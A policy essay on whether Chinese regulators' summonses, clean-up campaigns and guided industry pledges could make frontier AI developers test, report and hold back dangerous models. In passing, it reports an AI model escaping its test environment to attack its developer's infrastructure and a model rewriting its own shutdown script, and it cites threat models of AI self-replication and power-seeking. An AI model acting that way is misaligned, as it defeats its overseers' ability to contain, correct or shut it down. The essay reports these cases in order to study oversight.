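# Informal summonses and enforcement campaigns as tools for frontier AI safety in China

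## How summonses, campaigns and guided forums work, and what frontier safety would require

Chinese regulators often change what a technology company does without fining it or taking it to court. They call its managers in for a talk, run clean-up campaigns that last for months, and convene industry meetings where companies sign common pledges. The talk is called *yuetan* in Chinese. English translators usually write "interview", but "administrative summons" conveys the meaning better, since the regulator picks the subject and the company has to change something afterwards. Summonses and campaigns took shape in online content regulation, and regulators have since used them for data protection and AI.

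Frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available, pose a harder problem. One might help somebody build a biological weapon, or act outside human direction in a way that nobody can readily stop, which specialists call loss of control. People disagree about whether tools made for rumours and leaked data could get developers to test for such dangers, act on what they find and report what goes wrong. One view is that they could, because companies that depend on a regulator's goodwill respond quickly to its displeasure. Sceptics reply that officials can find banned videos by searching for them, but that searching won't reveal that a developer skipped a safety test. A middle position is to write binding duties first and use summonses to back them up.

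China has no single AI law or AI regulator. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, several agencies share the work, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the central role. The CAC drafts most of the AI-specific rules and coordinates enforcement online. It also runs filing, the registration and security assessment that a public generative AI service must complete before launch. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and helps set its standards and ethics rules. The Ministry of Public Security handles AI-enabled fraud, deepfake offences and other crime. The State Administration for Market Regulation covers competition and consumer protection, and has acted against businesses that trade on the names of well-known AI products.

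TC260 is the national committee that writes cybersecurity and data security standards. Most of what it publishes on AI is guidance or "recommended" standards, which are not legally enforceable. But regulators refer to recommended standards when they judge whether a company has complied with the law, so a TC260 text can matter more than its formal status suggests.

### The summons

CAC offices held some trial interviews and got companies to correct illegal practices before the regulator put the method in writing. MLex's *China’s Internet regulator publishes rules on handling online news service providers* (2015) reported the rules on 28 April 2015, the day they came out. The ten articles took effect that June, and China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services (2015)* lists them as still valid.

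The rules apply to internet news services. When officials find a serious violation, they call in the head of the company or its editor-in-chief. The grounds include ignoring complaints, spreading illegal information and making improper profits from publishing or deleting news. At the meeting, the officials give a warning, point out the problems and order the company to correct them. Chinascope's *China Tightens Internet Censorship by Interviewing Internet Companies*, which summarises a report by the state news agency Xinhua, also reports that the record of the talk goes into the company's annual inspection file, and that a company that fails to make the corrections may face closure, the loss of its licence or heavy fines.

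Because a model developer is not ordinarily a news service, the summons powers more likely to apply to it are in three national laws. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the new text took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). The law's summons clause is Article 58 in the English version by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Data Security Law's is Article 44 in DigiChina's *Translation*, and the Personal Information Protection Law's is Article 64 in China Briefing's *Personal Information Protection Law of the Peoples Republic of China* (2021).

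| Legal basis | What triggers the talk | Whom officials may call in | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC rules of 2015 | A serious violation by an online news service | The head or editor-in-chief | Correct the problems |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 58 | A relatively significant security risk in a network, or a security incident | The legal representative or principal person in charge | Rectify and remove the danger |
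| Data Security Law, Article 44 | A relatively major risk in data handling | The organisations and individuals concerned | Make changes or remove the risk, if officials require it |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 64 | A relatively high risk in handling personal information, or a security incident | The legal representative or person chiefly in charge | Rectify and remove the danger |

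"Rectification" here means the self-inspection and correction that a company carries out when a regulator demands it, often by a deadline.

Under all three laws, a risk is enough for officials to summon a company. They do not have to prove that the company broke a rule or wait until somebody gets hurt, which is useful when the potential harm is a catastrophe. But the risk has to lie in a network, data handling or personal information, and none of the clauses mentions what a model can do. An official could probably stretch Article 58 to cover a model that writes working cyberattacks, since that at least concerns network security. It would be harder to apply the article to a model that gives good advice on growing pathogens.

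If a company attends the talk and then does nothing, the regulator mostly falls back on whatever duty the company had neglected. Under Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law, a company that fails in its basic protection duties gets an order to rectify, a warning and possibly a fine of RMB 10,000 to 50,000. If it refuses to rectify, the fine rises to between RMB 50,000 and 500,000. The maximum is about $70,000, a trivial sum for a large AI company. (The ceiling of RMB 10 million applies to disasters such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions.) The Data Security Law is similar. Its Article 45 sets fines for breaches of three listed articles, and the summons clause is not among them, so the regulator cannot fine a company just for ignoring a talk.

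The Personal Information Protection Law carries heavier penalties. Article 66 covers any failure to meet the law's obligations. In serious cases, regulators can impose fines of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover and bar the managers responsible from senior posts for a time.

That law also lets officials require an audit instead of a talk. The company must hire an outside professional body to audit how it handles personal information, pay for the audit, and fix problems as the regulator requires. The law firm Han Kun (2025) explains that the company must submit the relevant report within 15 business days of the audit's completion. The company may not use the same auditor more than three times in a row. Unlike a talk, which may produce only a promise, a compulsory audit gives the regulator a document from someone other than the company's own managers.

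In administrative law, a summons falls somewhere between advice and a penalty. The CAC's draft enforcement procedures of September 2022, available in full in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), show roughly where. Officials open a case, collect evidence and, once they have proof of a violation, order the company to correct it. Before they decide on a penalty, they may hold an interview, which they must transcribe. If they still intend to punish the company, they must tell it the facts, reasons and legal basis, and hear its defence. The draft gives companies the right to a hearing for large fines, licence revocations and other heavy penalties, and the right to seek review or sue over the penalty decision, but neither right applies to the interview.

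The draft also gives the company a good reason to cooperate, because officials are to impose no penalty if the violation was minor, the company fixed it promptly and no harm followed. Fixing the problem soon after the meeting may well end the case. A summons is therefore stronger than advice, because the company has to act on it, but weaker than a penalty, because the company loses neither money nor a licence. None of this was new in 2022, since China Justice Observer also lists "public hearing and interview" as a step in the CAC's 2017 procedures. The CAC has since issued final provisions for its central and local offices, as MLex reported in *China's Internet regulator issues provisions on administrative enforcement procedures*.

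The interview in those procedures is a step toward a possible penalty. The summons clauses in the three laws are looser, since officials can use them when they see a risk, even if they have no penalty case in mind.

Summonses are common. In 2025 China's cyberspace authorities summoned 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings, fined 521 operators and shut down 9,637 websites and apps, according to a CAC report covered in Xinhua's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026). MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) shows that the CAC's local branches did the summoning. In Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, regulators held 259 enforcement interviews that year and penalised 15 companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*.

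Nationally, fines equal about 9% of summonses; in Changsha, penalties equal about 6% of interviews. These ratios don't show how many companies complied after being summoned, because the operators that paid fines may not be among those the CAC summoned, and a company that wasn't fined may not have been checked again. Closures far outnumbered summonses, so many sites were probably closed without a summons first. The totals also cover every sort of website and don't show how many AI developers the CAC summoned.

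### The campaign

In an enforcement campaign, agencies concentrate staff and publicity on a kind of violation for a limited time, whereas a summons targets a company. The best-known series is Qinglang ("clear and bright"), the CAC's annual internet clean-up.

An article by Liu (2023) in the newspaper *Legal Daily* shows the yearly routine. Niu Yibing, a deputy head of the CAC, announced the results for 2022: officials and platforms had removed more than 54.3 million pieces of illegal or harmful information, acted against 6.8 million accounts, taken down about 2,890 apps and mini-programs and closed over 7,300 websites. Niu also set nine priorities for 2023, ranging from paid posters who manipulate online discussion to children's online environment during the summer holiday.

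Individual campaigns then get their own public notices. The first campaign after the 2023 Spring Festival targeted rumours, impersonation, malicious hype and illegal profits among "self-media", the independent accounts that publish news and commentary. Niu said the crackdown was meant to bring immediate, visible results, after which the CAC would explore a permanent management system to keep the same abuses from returning. The CAC would also press platforms to manage these accounts better.

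Local offices do much of the work. Under the 2022 draft procedures, offices at or below the city level handle penalty cases in their own areas, provincial offices take major or complicated cases, and the national office takes cases of national scope. A higher office may also pass its cases to a lower one. In a nationwide campaign, companies therefore deal with officials from their own city or province, at least at first.

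None of this needs a new legal power. Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law already requires officials to order a network operator to stop transmitting banned information, delete it and keep the records, and Article 69 penalises operators that fail to comply. A campaign adds attention, because companies learn what the regulator currently cares about and local officials know that somebody will ask them for numbers.

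Those numbers measure the work done in items deleted, accounts closed and sites shut. This makes some sense for rumours, because each deletion removes part of the problem, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a dangerous capability inside a model. The CAC has nonetheless applied the format to AI, launching a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications in April 2026.

### The guided forum

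At a guided industry forum, companies adopt common pledges, overseen by a state body that convened or steered the meeting. The practice has some legal basis. Article 10 of the Data Security Law, in the Chinese text that DigiChina reproduces, directs industry associations to draw up codes of conduct and group standards on data security, strengthen self-discipline and guide their members.

The main example in AI safety is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recounts their history. A state-backed association, the China AI Industry Alliance, provided the venue and the common text. Seventeen leading companies signed in December 2024, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance. They promised to assess the safety of models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including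 by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They also promised a system for managing security vulnerabilities and fixing them promptly.

In July 2025 a second body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, convened a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that updated the text. Signatories now promised to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". Five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one. In this kind of forum, a friendly association supplies a text, leading companies sign it, and organisers use the next conference to toughen the wording and bring in more companies.

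The commitments are voluntary. Breaking one is not in itself illegal, so any pressure on a company to keep its promise has to come from elsewhere, such as the agencies that back the association.

### What a frontier safety obligation contains

China's AI Safety Governance Framework already covers the gravest AI risks, including the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons and the loss of human control over AI. TC260 and the national computer emergency response team published it in September 2024, under the CAC's guidance, and issued a second version a year later. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, the 2024 version left open the possibility that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that such a system might first make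 a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle.

The Framework is not binding, however. Zhang and colleagues find that China's current measures mainly target content and security harms. To pass the pre-launch assessment, a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. The amended Cybersecurity Law's new Article 20 on AI commits the state to strengthening risk prevention and security supervision but sets no detailed duties for companies.

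A duty that did fit the risks in the Framework would require the developer to test its model for dangerous capabilities, act on the results, secure the model, report incidents and show evidence of all this. The regulator would need to see something different for each of these five requirements.

Published tests such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench measure how much a model knows about dangerous biological agents or how well it handles laboratory research. For cyberattacks, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often an amateur could get complete attack code out of them. Chinese institutions can therefore do this sort of testing. To enforce a testing duty, though, the regulator has to know which version of the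 model the developer tested, how hard the testers tried to draw out the dangerous behaviour, and what all the scores were, including the unfavourable ones. A pass mark alone is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a dangerous model can pass a half-hearted test.

The lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) point out in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the generative AI rules exclude research and internal use that does not serve the public. A regulator that relied on those rules alone might not see a model until its developer was ready to sell it, which is late if the danger is that the model escapes control inside the company. Article 40 of the Cybersecurity Law offers a precedent for a better approach. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to test their networks every year and submit the results and their plans for improvement. A similar requirement could work for models, though Article 40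 as written covers networks.

To act on test results, a developer has to decide in advance which results would be unacceptable. It can do this in a frontier safety policy, a written commitment to apply set safeguards once a model crosses a stated capability threshold. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI drew up a Chinese template for such policies in July 2025. It has "yellow lines", which call for extra protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can stop further development or release. One red line is a model that lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. A regulator would need a dated copy of the thresholds from before the tests, because a developer could otherwise set them just above the model's score. It would also need to see whether the company then delayed the launch, what safeguards it added and whether they withstood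 attacks.

Security means protecting the model's weights, its trained parameters, from theft and sabotage. To check it, the regulator has to inspect access logs, the list of people and machines that can copy the weights, and the results of trial break-ins on site. Article 63 of the Personal Information Protection Law gives Chinese officials similar powers for personal information, letting them copy records, visit sites and, with approval, seal or seize equipment. Once the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to run or modify, there is nothing left to guard, so the only decision a regulator could usefully watch is whether to publish.

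Incident reporting depends on the developer noticing that something went wrong and being willing to tell. The regulator needs a definition of an incident, a deadline and a place to send the report. Zhang and colleagues compare the deadlines elsewhere:

- The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.
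- California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York's deadline for safety incidents is 72 hours.

China has some elements of an incident reporting system. TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and the Data Security Law already obliges companies to report data security incidents. But a regulator also needs to learn from staff, users or outside researchers about incidents that a company didn't report. Otherwise it can't distinguish a company that had no incidents from one that hid them. Summonses may discourage reporting, because a security incident is itself a ground for a summons under Article 58, and a company that reports one may prompt officials to summon its head. The European code tries to reduce this problem with the principle that a report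 is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The last part, evidence, determines how far the regulator can trust the other four. The regulator must be able to check the developer's account against something the developer does not control, such as raw test logs, an inspector's visit or an outside audit. China's closest model for this is its compulsory audit for personal information. For AI, Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties, and they envisage outside bodies testing and auditing open models, according to The Straits Times. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

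## The case that informal pressure could deliver frontier safety

China has no binding duty of this kind, and a complete one could take years to write. Supporters of informal pressure think officials can call in a developer now, tell it what worries them and leave the formal rules for later.

The thinking behind this is called agile governance. Hua's *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* traces the phrase to a World Economic Forum white paper of January 2018. Its best-known Chinese advocate is Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. In *Agile Governance*, a podcast recorded in June 2026, Xue told Kuo that regulators normally study a problem thoroughly, try to leave no gaps, and consult experts and stakeholders before they issue anything. By the time they finish, he said, AI has changed, so they have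 to move fast and accept that they "can't be accurate on everything". He also wants regulators and companies to stop treating each other as enemies.

The legal scholar Zhang Linghan similarly praises China's "rapid, targeted regulatory responses to concrete problems" in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). Some foreign analysts agree. In ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), the French researcher Tom Abram calls China "quite effective in targeting real problems", citing deepfakes, though Abram thinks the main aim is social stability and Party control of information.

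These arguments are about AI regulation in general. Two sources come closer to frontier models by discussing what China will do when one of its companies builds a model like Claude Mythos, the Anthropic system known for its hacking ability. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 podcast, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and the technology writer Kevin Xu expect Beijing to manage such a model through the system it already has. Hogue-Spears makes the same prediction in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. But all three are forecasting what officials would do, and none argues that summonses alone would make developers test for catastrophic risks. The full argument is a reconstruction from their separate points.

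### Few developers, and all of them need the state

Cyberspace officials summon thousands of websites and platforms a year, but few developers are at or near the frontier: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and perhaps a few more. The CAC could talk to all of them in a week. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that, at least until a year or two ago, it held weekly meetings with the companies' policy staff. At one of them, officials asked what attendees thought of the Hollywood writers' strikes.

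Such regular contact makes a surprise release less likely. Sheehan thinks it would be self-destructive for a company to launch a dangerous model without warning the CAC on the grounds that it had met every formal requirement. Xu says no Chinese company has ever skipped the advance notice or the registration.

Having few developers may also ease competitive pressure. A developer that delays a model alone loses customers to its rivals. If officials ask every developer for the same tests and delay, none falls behind the others, at least within China. This step is part of the reconstruction, but it is one of the better reasons to think informal pressure could work better than voluntary restraint.

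Officials also control things developers need, including permission to launch. According to Sheehan, companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the generative AI rules and worked through the first approvals. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public 16 days after the rules took effect.

Officials can also affect a developer's finances and staff. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) cites reports that authorities in Zhejiang province screened DeepSeek's potential investors and told headhunters to leave its employees alone, and that some employees surrendered their passports. State-owned companies and local governments were also rushing to adopt DeepSeek's models, and it would not want to lose them as customers. Cheng (2025) describes the state as investor, regulator and procurer of AI companies, and finds that local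 governments rely more on financial support than on coercion to bring these companies into line with Beijing's goals. A developer may therefore comply because it hopes for another grant, even if nobody has threatened it.

Access to computing power may also give officials leverage over developers, though this is mainly an inference. US export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, so a developer has reason to stay on good terms with anyone who could help it get more.

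But the government also depends on the companies. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese leaders feared China had fallen behind and gave companies more freedom. Sheehan thinks they became more willing to intervene once DeepSeek's success restored their confidence. A summons probably works best when the government feels secure enough to risk annoying the company.

### Speed and fit

China's generative AI rules were quick by the standards of legislation. The CAC published a draft in April 2023 and the final text in July, but that was still about eight months after ChatGPT's release. Xue says new frontier models now sometimes arrive within weeks of each other. A summons needs no draft or consultation, and a security risk is sufficient grounds for one, so officials could hold the talk within days.

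The United States recently showed how fast an informal request can work. According to Hogue-Spears, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, then released it broadly on 9 July after more testing. A White House official insisted that OpenAI had not needed permission. The request delayed a frontier release by 13 days without a formal order, although OpenAI had just seen Anthropic receive one.

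A summons can also fit a single model. A statute has to define which models it covers, perhaps by the computing power used in training or by a test score, and either line can go out of date. DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December 2026 compares each new model with existing ones instead. As Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains, the policy sorts models into three tiers in each area of risk:

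- L1 models are less capable in that area than the strongest open-weight model.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the best models that companies offer only through controlled channels.
- L3 models match or beat those too.

An official at a summons could use this comparison to ask whether the new model is better at hacking than anything people can already download. The question doesn't require an agreed legal definition of "frontier".

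This flexibility matters because filing has large gaps. Sheehan says that the required tests don't cover cyberattacks, and that developers don't repeat the full set for every update. DeepSeek and Alibaba have registered far fewer models than they have published. Regulators could summon a developer over an update that never went through filing. The CAC has already made at least one demand of this sort. According to Sheehan, during its 2026 campaign on AI applications, the CAC required MiniMax to add safeguards against generating malicious code.

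### Why a request can bind

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) why a mild regulator may get better results than a harsh one. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the base, where most cases end. If the company refuses, the regulator moves up to a warning, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the licence. It moves back down if the company cooperates.

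A company that believes the regulator will escalate has good reason to settle early, even if the regulator never uses its harshest penalties. The regulator also needs milder penalties, because if it can only shut a company down, it will rarely dare to do so, and the company will know the threat is weak.

China has most of the levels, though some come from laws that have little to do with AI safety.

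| Level | What officials can do | What it means for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Meet the company's policy staff | Cheap and frequent |
| Summons | Call in the company's head and demand rectification | A security risk is enough |
| Fine | Penalise a company that refuses to rectify a breach | Usually too small to matter |
| Withheld approval | Hold up the filing of a new service | Launches waited three to six months in 2023 |
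| Investigation | Open a security or antitrust case, or stop a share listing | Officials did this to Didi, Alibaba and Ant Group in the crackdown of 2020–22 |
| Closure | Shut the service or revoke a licence | Ends the business but cannot recall published weights |

Fines are weak, but officials can make up for that by withholding approval. Suppose officials ask for a one-month delay, and a developer that refuses risks having its next launch frozen for six months. If the developer cares only about lost time, it should agree whenever it thinks the chance of a freeze is above one in six. The threat can therefore work even if the developer thinks a freeze is unlikely, and the size of the fine hardly affects its decision.

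This reasoning assumes that the developer knows what will send it up the enforcement pyramid. Didi's trouble followed a US share listing and Alibaba was fined for monopolistic practices, so neither case shows what happens to a company that skips a safety test. Supporters can answer that a developer doesn't need an exact precedent to know that defying the CAC is a bad idea. That is probably true of a clear request such as "don't publish on Monday", but it is less convincing for "test thoroughly", because a developer can test poorly without openly defying anyone.

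### A dangerous model one week before release

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese developer plans to publish a model's weights in seven days, but its testers find that the model can discover unknown flaws in widely used software and combine them into working attacks.

The CAC can summon the developer only if someone there learns, within days, what the tests found, which version of the model produced the result, and that the company intends to publish the weights. The filing will not contain this information. The developer could volunteer it at a routine meeting, or an employee could report it. The CAC might also find the problem itself, since developers give it test accounts during filing, but only if its testers tried cyberattacks.

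Officials who did hear of a risk would probably take it seriously. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in the CAC's journal that Claude Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model marked a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking.

Within a day, the CAC could have the company's legal representative in its office. It could tell the company to stop the release, keep the test logs and the exact version tested, and restrict who can copy the weights. None of this takes much technical knowledge. Stopping the release would be the most valuable result of a summons, because nobody can take back weights once people have downloaded them.

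By day 7, the planned release date would pass without a release. The developer could use the week to repeat its tests without the online service's filters, because those filters aren't included with the weights. DeepSeek's policy already requires such tests for every model it intends to publish. Outside testers could try to reproduce the attacks through the CAC's accounts. This would give officials a second opinion on whether the danger is real, though a week is a short time to find out whether a new safeguard works.

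By day 30, the state could have begun repairing its own systems. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could fix their software. Sheehan expects a Chinese version to start with government systems and critical infrastructure, then extend to companies, and only later to the public. Meanwhile, the developer might sell monitored online access or prepare a weaker version for download. The CAC could also ask every other leading developer the same questions. A month would not be enough to fix everything, and the delay imagined in the *ChinaTalk* discussion was two to four months.

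MiniMax has since faced a similar situation. Its M4 model found serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software and chained vulnerabilities to escape its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public release and offered them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. But Ma, writing in the state-run *Global Times*, mentions no summons, and an expert quoted there calls the industry's new restrictions "self-initiated". The case shows that a Chinese developer can find a dangerous capability and hold it back, but it is not evidence that officials made it do so.

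A summons can also stop a release without making the model safe. ChinaTalk's article *China's Mythos Moment*, which shares its title with the podcast, includes an invented scenario in which the CAC summons Z.ai's leaders two days after they hand over a model. They agree on a weakened public version, and the government keeps the full one. The summons works as intended, but it makes only the Chinese state safer, and cyberattacks on other countries follow.

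### What has to be true

The case for informal pressure depends on factual claims that evidence could confirm or refute:

- **Developers look for the danger.** Sheehan says that Chinese companies test for extreme risks far less, and less skilfully, than American ones. A summons cannot act on a result that nobody has produced.
- **Officials hear about it before release.** The regular meetings suggest that they would. On the other hand, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, in July 2026 with no visible scrutiny, and one of the ChinaTalk article's contributors then raised the odds that a Chinese Mythos would come out the same way.
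- **Officials can judge the answer.** China has no equivalent of the government AI safety institutes abroad that specialise in frontier risks, Sheehan says. The state began building a safety benchmark for large models in 2026, but Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, gives data leaks and hallucinations as examples of what it addresses.
- **Compliance lasts.** A developer that postpones one release must also test the next model properly, when officials may be busy with something else.
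- **Honesty pays.** A developer that reports a bad result must not end up worse off than one that keeps quiet.
- **The state wants the delay.** Officials have to care more about the hazard than about the prestige, exports and growth that a strong open-weight model brings.

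## The case that summonses and campaigns do not suit frontier risks

Sceptics expect several of those conditions to fail. They argue that summonses and campaigns work when officials can see violations and count the ones they have dealt with, and that a skipped safety test is hard to see or count. They draw on research into campaign-style enforcement, most of it about pollution, crime and privacy, so applying it to frontier models requires some inference.

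### Why agencies run campaigns

The legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij, in *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016), describes long periods of lax enforcement in China, broken by short harsh ones. In the lax periods, officials inspect little, penalties are weak and companies have a lot of influence. Then, sometimes after a scandal, the central authorities pick a prominent target and watch local inspectors closely, and inspections and penalties increase. Van Rooij adds that Western governments run campaigns too.

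Xueguang Zhou, in *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, explains why the Chinese state keeps returning to campaigns. The country is vast, and orders pass through many layers of officials. Local officials know more than their superiors about local conditions, but their careers depend on those superiors' approval, so they avoid risk and may keep bad news to themselves. When ordinary administration fails, leaders interrupt it with a campaign that concentrates attention and resources on one goal. Around the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, a province where Zhou did fieldwork sent officials to every township near the capital for several months to keep order.

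Campaigns let an agency with too few inspectors get a lot done by borrowing staff, but those staff have other jobs to go back to. Zhou describes campaigns as short-term and intermittent. Leaders can't solve this by running them constantly, because a campaign that becomes routine no longer mobilises people.

*Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the app privacy campaigns that China's industry ministry and other agencies began in 2019. The agencies had app stores and private certification companies do much of the reviewing. Developers had as little as five business days to fix a problem before they risked being publicly named or having their app removed. By comparison, the US Federal Trade Commission takes an average of 294 days to investigate a children's privacy case. By June 2022, the ministry had reviewed more than 3.22 million apps,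 and app stores had removed at least 3,000. Six of the 18 engineers interviewed for the study thought the campaigns had reduced the number of invasive apps.

Numbers like these suit a system in which officials answer to distant superiors. A ministry can't easily tell how carefully a local office worked, but it can count reviews and removals. It could count AI developers' safety reports in the same way, even if the tests behind them were weak.

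Zhou's main historical case shows what can happen when leaders demand results that officials cannot verify. In 1768, rumours spread in southern China that sorcerers were stealing people's souls. Local officials judged correctly that these were isolated incidents, but the emperor suspected a rebellion and punished officials for supposedly covering it up. The officials then abandoned their own judgement and went looking for ringleaders. By November it was clear there was no rebellion, and the emperor called off the campaign. A regulator ordered to find dangerous AI capabilities, but without the skill to recognise them, could also produce many findings that do little to improve safety.

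Campaigns can have real and sometimes lasting effects. In *Campaign-Style Enforcement and Regulatory Compliance*, Nicole Ning Liu, Lo and colleagues (2015) found that campaigns improved compliance with China's energy-saving and emissions policy under the 11th Five-Year Plan when the government also offered incentives and made clear who was in charge. Dong, Ran and colleagues (2024) studied environmental summonses from 2014 to 2016 and argue that their effects can outlast the short term if real central government authority backs them. But Wang and Wang, who studied a campaign against organised crime, warn that campaigns make criminal justice swing like a pendulum. How far compliance falls after a campaign varies from case to case.

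Pollution control has had successes, but in *Clean Air at What Cost?* van der Kamp asks why a government that can force factories to close, including ones that obey the rules, doesn't make them meet legal pollution standards instead. Part of the answer may be that a closure is easy to see, whereas checking emissions takes repeated measurements. Similarly, officials can easily confirm that a developer has postponed a release, but not that the model is safe.

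### A state that wants AI to grow

Officials who did recognise a danger might still hold back. Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from spring 2024, argues that the Chinese state has too much invested in AI to regulate it strictly. The state's roles as investor and customer, which supporters of informal pressure see as leverage over developers, are in her view a reason for the state not to use that leverage. She adds that US chip controls and the economic slump of 2023 made the state even less willing to restrain the industry. Officials follow their leaders' priorities, so they enforce less once they sense that those leaders want growth.

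Zhang's main evidence is how the CAC softened its generative AI rules between April and July 2023. The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model to stop it producing illegal content, but the final text dropped the deadline. The draft also required AI output to be true and accurate, while the final text asks companies to take appropriate measures. Two weeks after the rules took effect, 11 companies had approval to launch. When Zhang was writing, she knew of no case in which the authorities had used the AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for an infringement.

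Zhang expects Beijing to act decisively once a risk is obvious, because a failure would damage the Party's legitimacy. But she worries that because AI risks are uncertain, leaders may not see the full harm until it is too late to reverse. She compares this with the government's late responses to Covid-19 and the 2021 energy crisis.

Some later events count against her account. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and two months later Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, as James Zhang and colleagues recount. In October 2026, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported that AI enforcement had intensified. The following month, the news digest AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) described planned standards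 that would address AI escaping human control, but gave no timetable.

Chinese AI regulation is therefore harder to call lax now than it was in 2024. But according to China Briefing, the increase in enforcement came from content labelling and rules for particular sectors. That fits Angela Zhang's distinction between strict control of information and leniency towards the industry. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) also concluded that frontier safety came second to AI development and economic growth. Zhang's claim about general leniency is now less convincing than her warning that the state may respond too late to a risk it can't yet see.

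### What officials can see from outside

A rumour or an unlabelled AI video does its harm in public, so officials can search for it, users can complain about it, and the item itself is the evidence. China's main standard for generative AI covers 31 risks, in areas such as content, discrimination and reliability. Officials can check for many of these by asking the model questions and reading the answers.

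A dangerous capability is harder to find. A model that could help someone make a pathogen may look ordinary until an expert asks it the right questions, perhaps after removing its safeguards. Unsafe internal use is harder still to detect, because a developer could use a new model on its own servers to write code or run experiments for months before anyone outside knew the model existed.

Outsiders can learn little from published test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The companies had published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine by launch. For 813, the researchers found no safety disclosure at all. Some of the companies may have tested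 privately. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results, according to James Zhang and colleagues. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer that publishes nothing has tested its models.

Outsiders can still discover some hazards. In November 2026, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A regulator concerned about loss of control should want results like this. But if outside testers have to wait for a model's release, they may find the problem only after thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

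Developers may also behave differently while officials are watching. One engineer told Jing and colleagues that most companies control app features through settings in the cloud, switch off the invasive ones during a review, and switch them back on after approval. Other engineers described companies that added plausible but misleading explanations to their privacy policies so that reviewers would accept unnecessary data collection. An AI developer could similarly give officials a heavily filtered model to test and loosen the filters later, or write an impressive safety report about a weak test.

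### A simple model of compliance

To see how much detection matters, suppose a company complies when the cost of complying, *c*, is less than *d* × *S*, where *d* is the chance that officials detect a violation and *S* is what the company would then lose. *S* includes fines, frozen approvals and lost business. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Duty | Cost *c* (yuan) | Detection *d* | Sanction *S* (yuan) | *d* × *S* (yuan) | Does it comply? |
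|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI content | 20 million | 0.9 | 500 million | 450 million | Yes |
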